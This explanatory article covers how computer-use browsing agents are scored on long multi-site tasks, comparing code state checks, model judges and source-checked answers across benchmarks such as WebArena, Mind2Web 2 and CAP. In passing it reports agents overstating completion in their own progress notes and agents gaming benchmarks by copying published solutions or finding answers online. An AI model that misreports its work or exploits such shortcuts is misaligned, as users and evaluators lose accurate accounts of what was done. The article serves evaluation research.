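# Evaluating computer-use agents on long browsing sessions across several real websites

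## What a multi-site browsing session is and how it is scored

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates software as a person does, by looking at the screen, moving the mouse and typing. In a web browser, it can search, set filters, fill in forms and copy what it finds into a document. Researchers compare such agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for deciding which attempts succeeded. The rule is easy to state for a small task. If a user asks what a two-year protection plan for a PlayStation 4 costs on Amazon, the agent's answer can be checked against one price. Another user might want ten specialists compared across the websites of several hospitals, with the findings in a spreadsheet and the pages still open. No single page or number can confirm that the agent has done all of this.

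### The loop

The model controls the browser through a harness, a program that runs the model, shows it the screen and carries out its actions. OpenAI's developer guide *Computer use* describes the cycle. The harness sends the model the user's request, and the model often begins by requesting a screenshot. Based on the screenshot, the model returns one or more actions, such as clicking at a certain position, scrolling or typing text. The harness performs them in order, takes a new screenshot and sends it back. The cycle repeats until the model returns no more actions, and any text it returns at that point is its final answer.

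Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the equivalent documentation for the Claude models, describes the same loop with a cap on the number of rounds, so that a stuck agent cannot run up costs forever. A session therefore ends when the model stops requesting actions or runs out of rounds. Anthropic's sample code counts the first case as a completed task without verifying that the task was done, and the same page warns that Claude sometimes assumes an action worked without checking the result. An agent's own statement that it has finished is thus weak evidence, and someone or something else has to score the session.

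A step is one call to the model, which receives the current state and returns one or more actions, so a step can include several clicks. *Odysseys* (Jang, Koh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 200 long web tasks, counts steps this way. In its tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 returned about two actions per step on average, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 always returned one. The main experiments capped every session at 100 steps. For Opus 4.6, 100 steps took about half an hour and cost about $2.50.

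A recorded session, which most papers call a trajectory, is the stored sequence of screenshots and actions from one attempt. It includes only what the harness captured.

### Ten knee surgeons

In one *Odysseys* task, a user who may need surgery on a torn knee ligament (the anterior cruciate ligament, or ACL) or on the meniscus, the cartilage that cushions the joint, wants a shortlist of the best surgeons in New York City. The agent must start in Google and create a spreadsheet named "Top ACL Surgeons NYC". For each strong candidate, it should open the surgeon's official hospital or practice profile in a separate tab, and keep the surgeon on the list only if that profile clearly mentions ACL reconstruction, meniscus repair or something very close. Each row needs the surgeon's full name, affiliation and specialty, a note on where the page mentions the procedure, and a direct link. The agent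 must continue until the sheet holds "exactly 10 verified NYC surgeons", keep all ten profiles open, and then add a short summary of which institutions appear most often.

GPT-5.4 took 93 steps on this task and scored 100%. It filled in the spreadsheet in a way most people wouldn't. After going through the ten profiles, it encoded the entire table as one string inside a script, decoded it when the script ran, and pasted it all at once so that every value landed in the right column.

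In a one-page task, such as finding out whether a named surgeon repairs torn ligaments, the agent reads a page and answers. In a multi-site session, the agent has to retain facts from many pages until it enters them in the spreadsheet, and the harness may not keep all those pages in the model's context. The harness for *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), an earlier web agent and benchmark, showed the model only the three most recent page views, along with its own earlier thoughts and actions. With that harness, an agent on its fifth surgeon would have only what it had written down about the first. If it had written down the wrong hospital, the mistake would carry over into the row and the summary, and the finished sheet would look as tidy as a correct one.

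The tabs are also part of the result because the user wants to inspect the profiles afterwards. An agent could fill in all ten rows correctly and still fall short if it followed a link in the wrong tab and lost a page. A screenshot normally shows the contents of one tab and only small titles for the others. Anthropic lists tab titles among the things Claude may need to zoom in to read.

After browsing, the agent still has to produce what the user asked for. Jang and colleagues found that when Opus 4.6 failed, it most often kept gathering information and never produced the document the user wanted. This happened in 6 of its 12 sessions with a score of zero. GPT-5.4 tended to stop too early. In 4 of its 7 sessions with a score of zero, it wrote a long and sensible plan and then stopped after a few steps, sometimes without having used the browser.

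Both are failures to judge when to stop, a problem that rarely arises on a single page. The user asking for surgeons specified how many to find, but the agent still has to judge whether each one qualifies. If it has filled ten rows and then notices that the eighth profile mentions only hip replacements, it has to search again with fewer steps left. Many other requests don't specify a number, so the agent must decide for itself when it has compared enough recipes or read enough reviews.

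### The vocabulary of scoring

The end state is the condition of the browser, websites and files when the agent stops, including the open tabs and their contents, the items in the shopping cart, and the data in files and records. A state check is a program that reads the end state to decide whether the agent succeeded. For the surgeons task, it could count the rows in the spreadsheet and compare the ten links with the addresses of the open tabs.

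A rubric is a checklist that splits a task into requirements, which a judge marks one by one. Jang and colleagues' rubric for the surgeon task has six requirements. In their task about fitting out a kitchen, one requirement is a product page that confirms whether a 5.5-quart pot comes in light green. The judge may be a person but is more often a model judge, a language model that decides from the evidence it receives whether the agent did the task. A model judge gave GPT-5.4 its 100% on the surgeon task.

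Rubric results can be summarized in two ways. The perfect rate is the share of tasks on which the agent met every requirement. The partial score is the average share of requirements the agent met per task, using any weights the benchmark assigns. The two can differ widely. For example, an agent that meets five of six equally weighted requirements on every task has a partial score of 83% and a perfect rate of zero.

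Scoring can also separate outcome, which is whether the agent reached the user's goal, from process, which is how well it acted given what it encountered. If a hospital's website is down all afternoon, a careful agent may do everything right and still return an incomplete list of surgeons. *Fara-1.5* (2026) reports the two separately for one of its benchmarks. An agent earns process success for taking the correct steps up to a critical point, and outcome success only if the final state is also correct.

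Any of these methods can err in two directions. A false positive is a failed attempt scored as a success, and a false negative is a successful attempt scored as a failure. To find out how often a model judge errs, researchers have people mark the same sessions and compare the verdicts. The obvious measure is the percentage on which they agree, but it can flatter a judge badly when nearly all attempts fail. Say that a person and a model judge each mark 100 sessions of a hard benchmark:

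| | Judge: success | Judge: failure |
|---|---|---|
| **Person: success** | 4 | 6 |
| **Person: failure** | 6 | 84 |

They agree on 88 sessions out of 100, which sounds good. Yet the judge missed six of the ten real successes, and six of the ten successes it reported were false. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

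Here p_o is the observed agreement, 0.88, and p_e is the agreement expected if both raters gave verdicts at random, each at their usual rate. Both mark 10% of sessions as successes, so they would agree on a success 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time and on a failure 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. That makes p_e 0.82 and kappa 0.06 / 0.18, or about 0.33. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means full agreement, so 0.33 suggests a poor judge. If the tasks were easier and both raters passed half of the sessions, the same 88% agreement would give a p_e of 0.5 and a kappa of 0.76, which suggests a fairly good judge.

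### From toy pages to long sessions

Early research used small pages that could be controlled completely. *World of Bits* (Shi, Karpathy and colleagues, 2017) had agents do web tasks with keyboard and mouse actions, and stored web traffic so that the sites would not change. Its collection of miniature tasks, MiniWoB, used synthetic pages of 160 by 210 pixels. *Reinforcement Learning on Web Interfaces Using Workflow-Guided Exploration* (Liu, Guu and colleagues, 2018) extended this to MiniWoB++, whose longest listed tasks take a perfect agent 13 steps. A program returns +1 or −1 at the end of each task. *WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) moved to full-size, self-hosted websites: a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service and a system for managing an online store, along with a map and a copy of Wikipedia. It was the first web environment to include tasks across several tabs, and code checked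 many of its 812 tasks by inspecting the sites' databases and pages. The best agent at the time completed 14% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people. *ColorBrowserAgent* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) later reached 71%.

Other benchmarks used the live web. *WebVoyager* had 643 tasks on 15 real sites, but it allowed at most 15 steps and disabled multiple tabs, and within about a year developers were reporting scores near 90%. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) showed that the benchmark itself accounted for part of this, since a program that ran one Google search and opened one of the results could solve 51 of 100 sampled tasks. The paper's replacement benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live sites, though it counts a task as hard if a person needs 11 steps. As the strongest models neared the maximum scores on such tests, benchmark builders turned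 to longer work on several sites. Mind2Web 2 (2025) has 130 long research tasks, and *Odysseys* followed in 2026. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has 420 tasks that use three websites each on average and require awkward operations such as dragging a map or reading a chart. Tests of general computer use also became longer. The average task took under 30 steps in the first OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop work, and takes more than 250 in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026).

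### Three views on checking success

As tasks got longer, benchmark builders chose different ways to score them. *WebArena* uses code to inspect the end state. *Mind2Web 2* checks each claim in the agent's final answer against its source, an approach that Xu and colleagues build on. For the surgeons, this would mean opening the ten links and looking for the ligament surgery on each page. *Odysseys* has a model judge go through the recorded session with a rubric.

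All three would probably agree about a session that went smoothly, but they differ on the awkward cases. They differ on what a screenshot proves, such as whether a row of shortened tab titles shows that ten profiles were open, or whether a picture of a map shows that the agent compared two places on it. They also differ on what fulfils a request. When two yoga studios' websites would not load, Opus 4.6 took class schedules from an internet archive that were nearly two years old, and it received full marks for a task in which the user wanted the next three upcoming classes. It is also disputed whether a model judge can be trusted to notice such a problem among a hundred screenshots, and whether to test on live websites, where a surgeon's profile may vanish overnight, or on frozen copies. And if an agent has nine good surgeons in its sheet when it reaches the step limit, a benchmark can give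 it nearly full credit or none.

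## The case for checking the end state with code

One WebArena task has the agent ask on a forum whether the user needs a car in New York City. Zhou and colleagues score it with a few lines of code. When the agent stops, the code finds the newest post and passes the agent if the post's web address belongs to the New York forum and its text contains "a car in NYC". Nothing else affects the score, including the menus the agent used, the number of wrong turns it took and its final report.

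Checking the end state with code ignores the agent's own report, which is an advantage because agents sometimes overrate their work. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, had GPT-5.5 keep notes on its progress through 165 WebArena tasks. In their best-scoring setup, 102 attempts still counted as failures after people had reviewed them. In 18 of those, the agent had recorded the task as at least 80% complete, including seven it had recorded as 100% complete. Such notes could mislead a judge that reads them, but they don't affect a program that only checks whether a forum post exists.

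A state check also returns the same verdict every time it runs on the same end state, and anyone who doubts the verdict can read the code. *OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 1,000 desktop tasks with coded checks, contrasts this with model judges, whose verdicts can shift with the wording of the prompt. Looking up a database record takes a moment, while a model judge may have to go through a hundred screenshots. Writing the check takes more effort. Three of the WebArena paper's authors wrote its programs, and they had to carry out each task in full to find out what a correct result looked like.

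Checking the result also leaves the agent free to choose its route. Some earlier benchmarks compared the agent's actions with a reference sequence and so penalized agents that found another way. Wei and colleagues could use the same checks to score agents that use a computer in entirely different ways. On 343 tasks that suit both methods, Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded on 73% when it clicked through the programs' windows and on 67% when it typed commands. Typing commands took less than a quarter of the time.

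### What the programs read

For tasks that end in a short answer, WebArena compares text. If the user asks which customer has cancelled most often, the agent must answer "Samantha Jones" and nothing more. If the user asks for the customer with a certain phone number, the agent can phrase its reply freely as long as it includes both "Sean Miller" and "sean@gmail.com". When an answer can be written in many ways, such as "2h58min" or "2:58" for the walking time between two places, GPT-4 decides whether the reply means the same as the reference, so even the original WebArena did not rely on code alone. Some tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop's website doesn't list, and the agent passes by reporting that the task can't be done.

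Other tasks require the agent to reach a page or change something. For these tasks, the program first locates the relevant evidence and then tests it. When a user wants to see the proposed code changes assigned to them, the program checks that the final web address is the one for the correctly filtered list. When the task is to change a website, the program may query the site's database or read one element of a page, as it does with the forum post.

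WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks on the business platform ServiceNow, compares fields in the platform's records with the expected values. If an agent fills in a form but never submits it, the form can look complete on the screen, but the check will find no record. OSWorld does the same kind of check for a whole computer. Its agents work in a virtual machine, and when they stop, code fetches the relevant file or setting and compares it with what the task required.

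Code that checks the end state usually looks only for the change the user requested. Suppose a user asks an agent to move one meeting, and the agent moves it but also deletes another. A program that checks only the first meeting will report success. *Fara-1.5* also checks for unrequested changes on six replica websites, including an email service and a calendar, whose databases its developers control. They save the database before and after the session, and a tool called sqldiff lists every row that differs. A model judge then reads the list and decides whether it matches the intended change "and nothing else". The deleted meeting would appear in the list even if no screenshot showed that day of the calendar. For tasks that only require looking something up, the developers work out the right answer in advance and compare the agent's reply with it.

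In this mixed method, code finds the changes and a model judge interprets them. Interpreting the changes is a much smaller task than reviewing a whole session, and *Fara-1.5* reports that this judge makes fewer errors than the one it uses on live websites.

### Code and a model judge on the same sessions

Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches by having people, coded checks and a model judge score 120 completed sessions from OpenComputer. The code and the judge used the same checklists. The judge first read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the steps that mattered, then looked at the screenshots from those steps. It could also request more, so it was not limited to the final screenshot. The code matched the human verdict on 113 sessions, and the judge matched it on 95.

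The gap was narrower on individual checklist items, where agreement was 97.3% for the code and 92.2% for the judge. An OpenComputer task averages about seven items, and one wrong item can flip the verdict on the whole task, so small differences on items add up to a larger gap on tasks.

In one of the paper's examples, an agent was asked to enter "alpha" and "beta" in two neighboring cells of a spreadsheet, but it typed both words into the first cell. A judge can miss this error because the lines between cells are thin and the result looks almost right on the screen. A program that reads the file finds that the second cell is empty.

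The result is strong evidence for code, with two qualifications. The first is that Wei and colleagues had already debugged their checks. They ran an agent on 450 practice tasks and compared the code's verdicts with those of a model. The two disagreed on something in 159 cases, and the code was wrong in 76 of these. An automated procedure fixed 68 of these 76 cases. On the 120 sessions, the code agreed with people 85.2% of the time before the repairs and 94.1% after, compared with 79% for the model judge. More than half of the code's lead therefore came from debugging, and a model judge helped to find the bugs.

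In one of those cases, the agent had to import three photos into the program darktable, give them star ratings and attach a tag. It did everything correctly, but the checking program marked four of the ten requirements as failed because it looked for the tag in the wrong database file. Such an error produces the same wrong result every time, which makes it easier to track down but doesn't prevent it.

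A second qualification is that Wei and colleagues kept only tasks that code could check. They set aside 17 tasks with at least one requirement that code could not fully verify. In a diagram, for instance, a program can confirm that two boxes and an arrow exist, but it may not be able to tell whether the arrow visibly connects the boxes. The result of 113 out of 120 therefore applies only to desktop tasks suited to checking by code.

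### Good work that code rejects

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (July 2026), Dong, Ma and colleagues examined older benchmarks whose checks had not been specially repaired in this way. They sampled 150 published sessions from a range of agents, all scored as failures by one of five benchmarks, and checked whether each failure was genuine.

Each session received one of four labels: genuine failure, false negative, broken task, or unclear if the evidence was inconclusive. A broken task was one no agent could have completed, because the instructions were impossible, the reference was out of date or the environment prevented completion.

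GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently labeled all 150 sessions, using the agent's reasoning, actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then labeled 104 of the sessions without seeing any other labels. These were the 74 sessions on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause, plus 30 on which they agreed. When the people reviewing a session agreed, their label became final, and a majority vote resolved disputes. The other 46 sessions kept the label that both models had given.

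Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 were wrong. That is 15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval from 10.4% to 22.0%.

| Benchmark | What the check reads | Recorded failures | False negatives | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Final state of the machine and its programs | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | Answer, web address, page contents | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% |
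| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% |
| WorkArena | ServiceNow records and fields | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | Answer, against a reference | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% |
| All | | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% |

AssistantBench differs from the other benchmarks because it sends agents to the live web and checks only their answers. All five of its wrong verdicts came from broken tasks, such as one where a search engine returned an error. Excluding AssistantBench, 18 of 127 verdicts (14%) were wrong.

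In one WebArena session, the agent had to list which of the top ten posts in a forum about books recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the check failed it. In an OSWorld task, the user wanted to see the battery percentage, but no agent could have passed because the virtual machine had no battery and the folder where Linux keeps battery data was empty.

WorkArena's checks made no errors in 24 sessions, which fits the idea that checks work best where a task has one correct record and the program can read it directly. WebArena's checks made five errors in 23 sessions, all from comparing the wording of answers. But the samples are small. By the method Dong and colleagues used for their intervals, the true error rate could be as high as 14% for WorkArena and anywhere from 10% to 42% for WebArena.

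The labels are uncertain too. On the 104 sessions that everyone reviewed, the share of verdicts judged wrong ranged from 7.7% when the Claude model was the labeler to 20.2% when one of the human groups was. Cohen's kappa between the two human groups was 0.59. These sessions were deliberately difficult, since they included every one on which the models had disagreed. Even so, differences in judgment make the 15.3% more uncertain than its confidence interval shows.

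Gan and colleagues provide a larger sample for WebArena. They tested GPT-5.5 in four setups on the same 165 tasks and reviewed every failure. The original checks recorded 468 failures, of which 47, or one in ten, were actually successes. Some answers were correct but in the wrong format, and in other cases the check failed to detect a change the agent had made. One in ten is close to the 10.7% of false negatives that Dong and colleagues found across all five benchmarks, so their 21.7% for WebArena is probably too high. However, Gan and colleagues overturned a verdict only when the evidence clearly showed that the agent had met the request.

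Errors like these also distort comparisons. In one setup, GPT-5.5 passed 49 tasks when allowed 15 steps but only 43 when allowed 25, so the extra steps seemed to make it worse. After the corrections, the totals were 58 and 57.

Faulty tasks also matter more as agents improve. Suppose a benchmark marks every attempt at 5% of its tasks as a failure, however good the attempt. The best early agent on WebArena scored 14%, so these tasks would make up about 6% of its failures. Wang and colleagues' agent scores 71%, so they would make up 17% of its failures. Developers who study that agent's failures to find its weaknesses would spend a good part of their time on faults in the benchmark.

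### Bad work that code accepts

Dong and colleagues looked only at runs recorded as failures, as did Gan and colleagues, so their corrections could only raise scores. Neither study can show how often code checks pass work that an agent did badly or not at all.

If a check only requires "Sean Miller" to appear in the answer, an agent that lists every customer in the shop will pass. ServiceNow describes a similar error in the documentation for *WebArena-Verified*, the revised WebArena it maintains. The user wanted data from a page, and the agent passed without retrieving it because the original check only confirmed that the agent had reached the right page.

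Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, searched more broadly for undeserved credit. They examined 2,385 recorded attempts, mostly at coding, research and science tasks, to see whether the benchmark had left a shortcut open, such as a published solution or a file with the answers, and whether the agent had earned credit by using it. A model judge looked for evidence in each attempt, and a further step checked its findings against the records. The share of attempts with a confirmed problem ranged from zero on several benchmarks to 67% on a set of science tasks, where agents often found the paper a task came from and copied its solution. In one case, an empty submission received full marks because the scoring program failed to reject it.

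These figures do not carry over directly to browsing. Some of the groups contained only attempts that had already looked suspicious, and many of the shortcuts involved answers the agent could access, which is a different fault from a badly written state check. On the one large browsing suite in the study, the judge found problems in 3 of 300 attempts. That is somewhat reassuring, but those tasks end in an answer. It is still unknown how often a state check wrongly passes a long session in which the agent has filled carts and changed records on several sites. *Fara-1.5*'s comparison of databases is the most direct defense against one kind of false positive, since it reveals unrequested changes.

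### Repairing WebArena

ServiceNow revised WebArena to fix known faults in its checks while still using code to do the checking. *WebArena Verified* describes a review of all 812 tasks that clarified ambiguous instructions and corrected checks that did not match the request. It reports that the revision reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent tested.

The revised benchmark requires the agent to submit its answer in a fixed structure. The agent declares whether it retrieved data, changed something or only navigated to a page, and whether it succeeded or met a particular kind of error. In the documentation's example, the user asks for the number of successful orders each month from January to May. The agent returns a list of months and counts, and the program converts this list and the reference answer to a common form, so that "Jan" and "January" count as the same month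 and no model judge is needed. The agent that only navigated to the page would now fail because it would have declared the wrong kind of task.

To check what the agent did on the websites, the program reads a log of the traffic between the browser and the server. Researchers can therefore rescore an old session using improved checks, without starting up the websites, and a change in a page's layout no longer breaks the check.

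But the log brings back some of the rigidity that checking the end state was meant to avoid. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) notes that the new check requires one specific request from the browser, which an agent may never send if it achieves the same result through a website's programming interface. To compare such agents fairly with ones that click, the paper adopted the revised task instructions and corrected reference answers but kept WebArena's older checks of answers and page contents. The problem is smaller when all the agents work through a browser, although they too can sometimes reach the same result with different requests.

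A repaired benchmark still needs maintenance. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the revised benchmark's 812 tasks because the copy of Wikipedia they required was no longer available for download.

### Other people's websites

All these methods depend on privileged access to the websites. WebArena's websites and the *Fara-1.5* replicas run on machines that the researchers control. WorkArena uses a real commercial platform, but the people who built the benchmark work for the company that owns the platform. TinyFish's *What WorkArena's Task Design Makes Visible* notes that this gave them direct access to the rules behind the platform's forms and permissions, which outside researchers lack.

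On an ordinary shop, airline or hospital website, only the owner can read the database. *Fara-1.5* acknowledges this problem and scores sessions on live websites with a model judge instead. Code can still read the addresses of the open tabs, the contents of the pages and any other data on the user's side, including files the agent produced. This is often useful, but a confirmation page is weaker evidence of a booking than the booking record.

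Even with full access, evaluators would still have to decide what counts as a correct result. XLANG, the group behind OSWorld, describes a task that required joining two data files but did not specify what to do with their header rows, so the check had to accept every valid way of joining them. Another task was to set a custom background in a code editor. XLANG had marked it as impossible, but an agent then did it with an extension the group had not thought of.

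Those tasks involve two files and one program, while the request for ten knee surgeons in New York is much more open-ended. Code could count the rows and match the links to the tabs, but it could not compare the names with a reference list, because many different lists of ten would satisfy the user. It could search each profile for "ACL reconstruction", but the user also accepts meniscus repair or something very close, and hospitals describe the same work in different words. A longer list of search terms would catch more of the good profiles, but it would also catch pages that mention the operation only in a menu or in an article about another doctor, so a person or a model would have to read the pages to tell them apart.

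## The case for checking the final answer against its sources

A patient looking for a knee surgeon wants one who does the operation, with a link to a page confirming it. It doesn't matter to the patient whether the agent found that page through Google, a hospital directory or a guess at the web address. On this view, a benchmark can grade the answer and ignore the browsing session, as long as the answer includes its sources. The method needs no access to anyone's database, and it works even for commercial products that don't show how they browse, because the judge needs only the text they return.

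### Matching a reference answer

The simplest way to grade an answer is to compare it with one that a person worked out beforehand. Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues (2024), in *AssistantBench*, collected 214 questions from 53 people, many of whom had recently researched the question for themselves. One question is which Daniel Craig film under 150 minutes on Netflix in the US has the highest IMDb rating. A program compares the agent's answer with the reference. For text, it measures how many words the two share. For numbers, it gives partial credit:

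score = max(0, 1 − log₁₀(larger number / smaller number))

If a daycare center charges $2,000 a month and the agent reports $1,000, the ratio is 2 and the score is about 0.70, which is high for an answer that is half the actual price.

A match also doesn't show where the answer came from. In Yoran and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 Turbo scored 22.2 out of 100 with no web access and only 11.1 when it used a browser. The browsing agent gave no answer to nearly two thirds of the questions, while the model working from memory answered almost all of them and often made up facts. The best system, which browsed first and answered from memory when that failed, scored 26.4.

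Fixed references also go out of date. Yoran and colleagues dropped questions whose answers would soon change and added dates to others. Even so, they expected 41% of the answers to hold for about a year but not necessarily longer. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) later ran 12 models, including GPT-5, on 33 of the tasks. GPT-5 came out more than a year after the benchmark, so by then a correct answer could have differed from the reference. Yoran and colleagues also had to leave out a question about whether any Billy Joel tickets that year cost under $100 and weren't in a restricted-view section. Such questions are a good reason to send an agent to a live website, but a fixed reference can't cover them.

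Another weakness is that an agent searching the web may come across the benchmark itself. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes search results that point to the benchmark, pages that repeat a test question, and pages that give its answer. An agent that finds the answer this way can match the reference answer without doing the research.

Reference answers still work for long tasks about stable facts. *VeriWeb* (2025) has 302 tasks that took people an average of 272 steps each. Each task has about four subtasks with fixed answers, so evaluators can start an agent partway through and find out which part it can't do. The best system tested solved 10.3% of the tasks in full.

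### Opening the cited pages

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the reference answer with a list of conditions that any good answer must meet. In one of its 130 tasks, the user has $200 to $600 to spend on five pieces of white furniture from IKEA, including a wardrobe with two doors. Many shopping lists could qualify, and prices change, but the conditions are known in advance. The agent must also give a link for every claim, so the judge can check whether the answer meets the conditions and whether the cited pages support it.

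Each task has its own Python script, which uses a language model to extract the names, prices and links from the answer without adding anything. The model then compares each claim with the text and a screenshot of the cited page. Because a price may change before grading starts, a program saves the cited pages beforehand, and people fetch any pages that block automated visits. Researchers call this approach "agent-as-a-judge". *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of such methods, defines an agentic judge as one that carries out explicit checks and bases its verdict on the results.

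The agent is responsible for supporting its claims. Gou and colleagues make the source check essential where a user could reasonably expect a source, so a true claim without a valid link fails. *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of judges, has a similar rule. The judge may search for evidence of a fact if the agent's links are insufficient, but it must not look for a link the agent should have supplied. A claim the judge still can't verify scores zero.

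Gou and colleagues tested nine systems and human participants between April and June 2025. OpenAI Deep Research did best among the systems, with a partial score of 54% and a perfect rate of 28%. People reached 79% and 54% on a subset of 30 tasks. OpenAI's Operator, which worked through a browser as a person does, reached 26% and 10%.

Operator failed some tasks because it cited sources incorrectly. In one task, it found the right page about a fellowship, then reported a link that was wrong by a few words. Someone watching the session would have seen it reach the correct page, but the user got a useless link. People examined the answers of five systems for errors. OpenAI Deep Research gave invalid links or claims that its sources didn't support in 23% of tasks, and the other four systems did so in at least half. A judge that read only the answers could have missed many of these errors.

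To check the judge, Gou and colleagues had a person independently mark 720 requirements in 30 answers. The person and the judge disagreed on 35. A developer of the judges reviewed these with the person and concluded that the person had been wrong in 27 cases. In one more case, two sources gave different years. The remaining seven were errors by the judge, about 1% of the 720 requirements. In four of the seven, the evidence was in a collapsed section of the page that the saved copy didn't show.

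An error rate of 1% is impressive, but it applies to individual requirements, and the seven errors could have affected up to seven of the 30 answers. The review also covered only disagreements between the person and the judge, so it would have missed any item that both got wrong.

The method limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Gou and colleagues assume that the cited pages are truthful and that a single page can settle each claim. They exclude vague requests, requests for constantly changing information such as exchange rates, and most requests for the "cheapest" item or a complete list. The Billy Joel question would fit only partly, because an agent that finds a ticket can link to it, but no single page proves that there are none. Likewise, a hospital profile can confirm that a surgeon repairs knee ligaments, but not that she is among the ten best in New York.

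Questions of this kind can also go out of date, even if they have no reference answers. In October 2025, Gou and colleagues changed several tasks from fixed dates to periods relative to the day of the test.

### Building requests from site cards

Writing the tasks and scripts for Mind2Web 2 took at least 1,000 hours, or nearly eight hours per task. For CAP, published in August 2026, Xu and colleagues automated much of this work. They built its 420 tasks around a set of operations to find out which ones agents struggle with.

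A browser agent first explored each of 108 websites and wrote a site card for it. The card lists what users can do on the site, which awkward actions this requires, such as dragging a map, and what they have to interpret visually, such as a trend in a chart. People checked 36 of the cards and found 92% of the entries correct. Most of the wrong entries described controls that the agent expected to exist but hadn't seen.

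The next stage combines the sites into requests. Xu and colleagues sorted the sites into 24 groups, such as academic search, code hosting and real estate, and had a language model rate which groups belong together. For example, code hosting fits with academic search, because someone who finds a paper may well want its code, but it probably doesn't fit with real estate. The program starts from the group it has used least, and the model picks three to six groups that go well with it. The model then uses the site cards to propose requests in which the result from one site determines what to do on the next.

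For example, an agent might have to find five artworks about Greek mythology on display at the Getty museum and then a video about each mythological figure. It can't know which figures to search for until it has checked the Getty's website. By contrast, the instructions rule out a request to look up the flu level, then foods that strengthen the immune system, then recipes, because the flu level has no effect on the later steps.

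Eight reviewers accepted 512 of the 600 proposals. The model filled in the details, and twelve annotators reviewed the finished tasks and carried out each one on the live websites. The average task requires seven awkward actions and four visual readings.

The requests state a goal and leave the agent to work out the steps. If a user asks for tutorial videos under ten minutes, for example, the agent has to realize that a duration filter would help. The answer must also include the facts needed to check each condition. If the user wants products rated above 4.5, the agent has to report each rating and link to its source. Xu and colleagues require this to try to make the written answer evidence of what the agent did on the site.

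Finally, a language model writes the scoring script from the task and its list of operations. The model may use only approved functions, and it revises the script if the script crashes or fails a logic check. Gou and colleagues had people refine every script. Xu and colleagues checked a sample of 50 scripts and judged that 48 captured the task correctly. Of the remaining two, one was too lenient about missing information and one didn't fully cover a repeated requirement.

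### How one failed item zeroes a branch

Mind2Web 2 and CAP arrange the requirements in a tree and calculate the score with the same formula. Each item at the end of a branch scores 0 or 1. Every other point in the tree, v, gets its score s(v) from the items or branches directly below it. Some of these are critical, K(v), and the rest are non-critical, N(v):

- s(v) = 0 if anything in K(v) scores below 1.
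- s(v) = the average score of N(v) if everything in K(v) scores 1 and N(v) isn't empty.
- s(v) = 1 if everything below v is critical and scores 1.

This is called gate-then-average. Critical items act as a gate. Failing one sets the branch's score to zero, while passing one only allows the non-critical items to count. The idea is that partly meeting a condition is often useless, as when someone who needs a white wardrobe with two doors is offered one with a single door.

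In one CAP task, a user writing a science-fiction script wants films, reviews, novels, research papers and YouTube videos about the ethics of AI. Here is a simplified tree for it, with three non-critical branches and invented results:

| Branch | Critical items | Non-critical items | Branch score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels | Ratings match the cited pages: 1 | Authors correct: 1; themes taken from reviews: 0 | 0.5 |
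| Papers | Each has over 100 citations: 1; links work: 1 | None | 1 |
| Videos | Each is longer than 15 minutes: 0 | Titles correct: 1; channels correct: 1 | 0 |

The overall score is (0.5 + 1 + 0) / 3 = 0.5. Suppose the videos branch failed because one video lasted 14 minutes. If it had lasted 16, the branch would have scored 1 and the task 0.83. If the script had marked the videos branch as critical, the short video would have reduced the task's score to 0. In CAP, the language model that writes the script decides what is critical, so its choices can affect a score as much as the agent's mistakes do.

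### A test on which people score 10%

Xu and colleagues tested five commercial browser agents and three models running in the open-source framework Browser-Use. Twelve computer science graduate students from the annotation team provided the human baseline. All attempted the same 198 tasks, and the same judge scored them.

| | Perfect rate | Partial score |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 8.0% | 23.0% |
| Fellou | 7.0% | 24.0% |
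| Comet | 6.0% | 48.0% |
| Genspark | 5.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Browser-Use) | 5.0% | 21.0% |
| Dia | 4.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (Browser-Use) | 2.9% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 (Browser-Use) | 2.0% | 15.0% |
| People | 10.0% | 35.0% |

Comet earned twice as much partial credit as most of its rivals but completed fewer tasks perfectly than Manus or Fellou. It also produced about 104,000 tokens (word fragments) per task, while the other commercial agents produced 3,000 to 8,000. Xu and colleagues suggest that Comet did much of the intermediate work correctly but failed to combine the results into a complete answer. The leaders' rates of perfect completion are too close to rank them. Manus and the human participants, for example, differ by about four tasks out of 198.

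A human score of 10% is strange because people had already completed the benchmark's tasks to confirm that they were possible. Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for it. The tasks involve up to 14 websites and more awkward operations than most people can reliably complete in the hour allowed, and a perfect score requires every item to pass, including the format. When they reviewed failed human attempts, they found that people could typically do each step but left out one constraint in a long task. Xu and colleagues therefore consider the partial score more informative.

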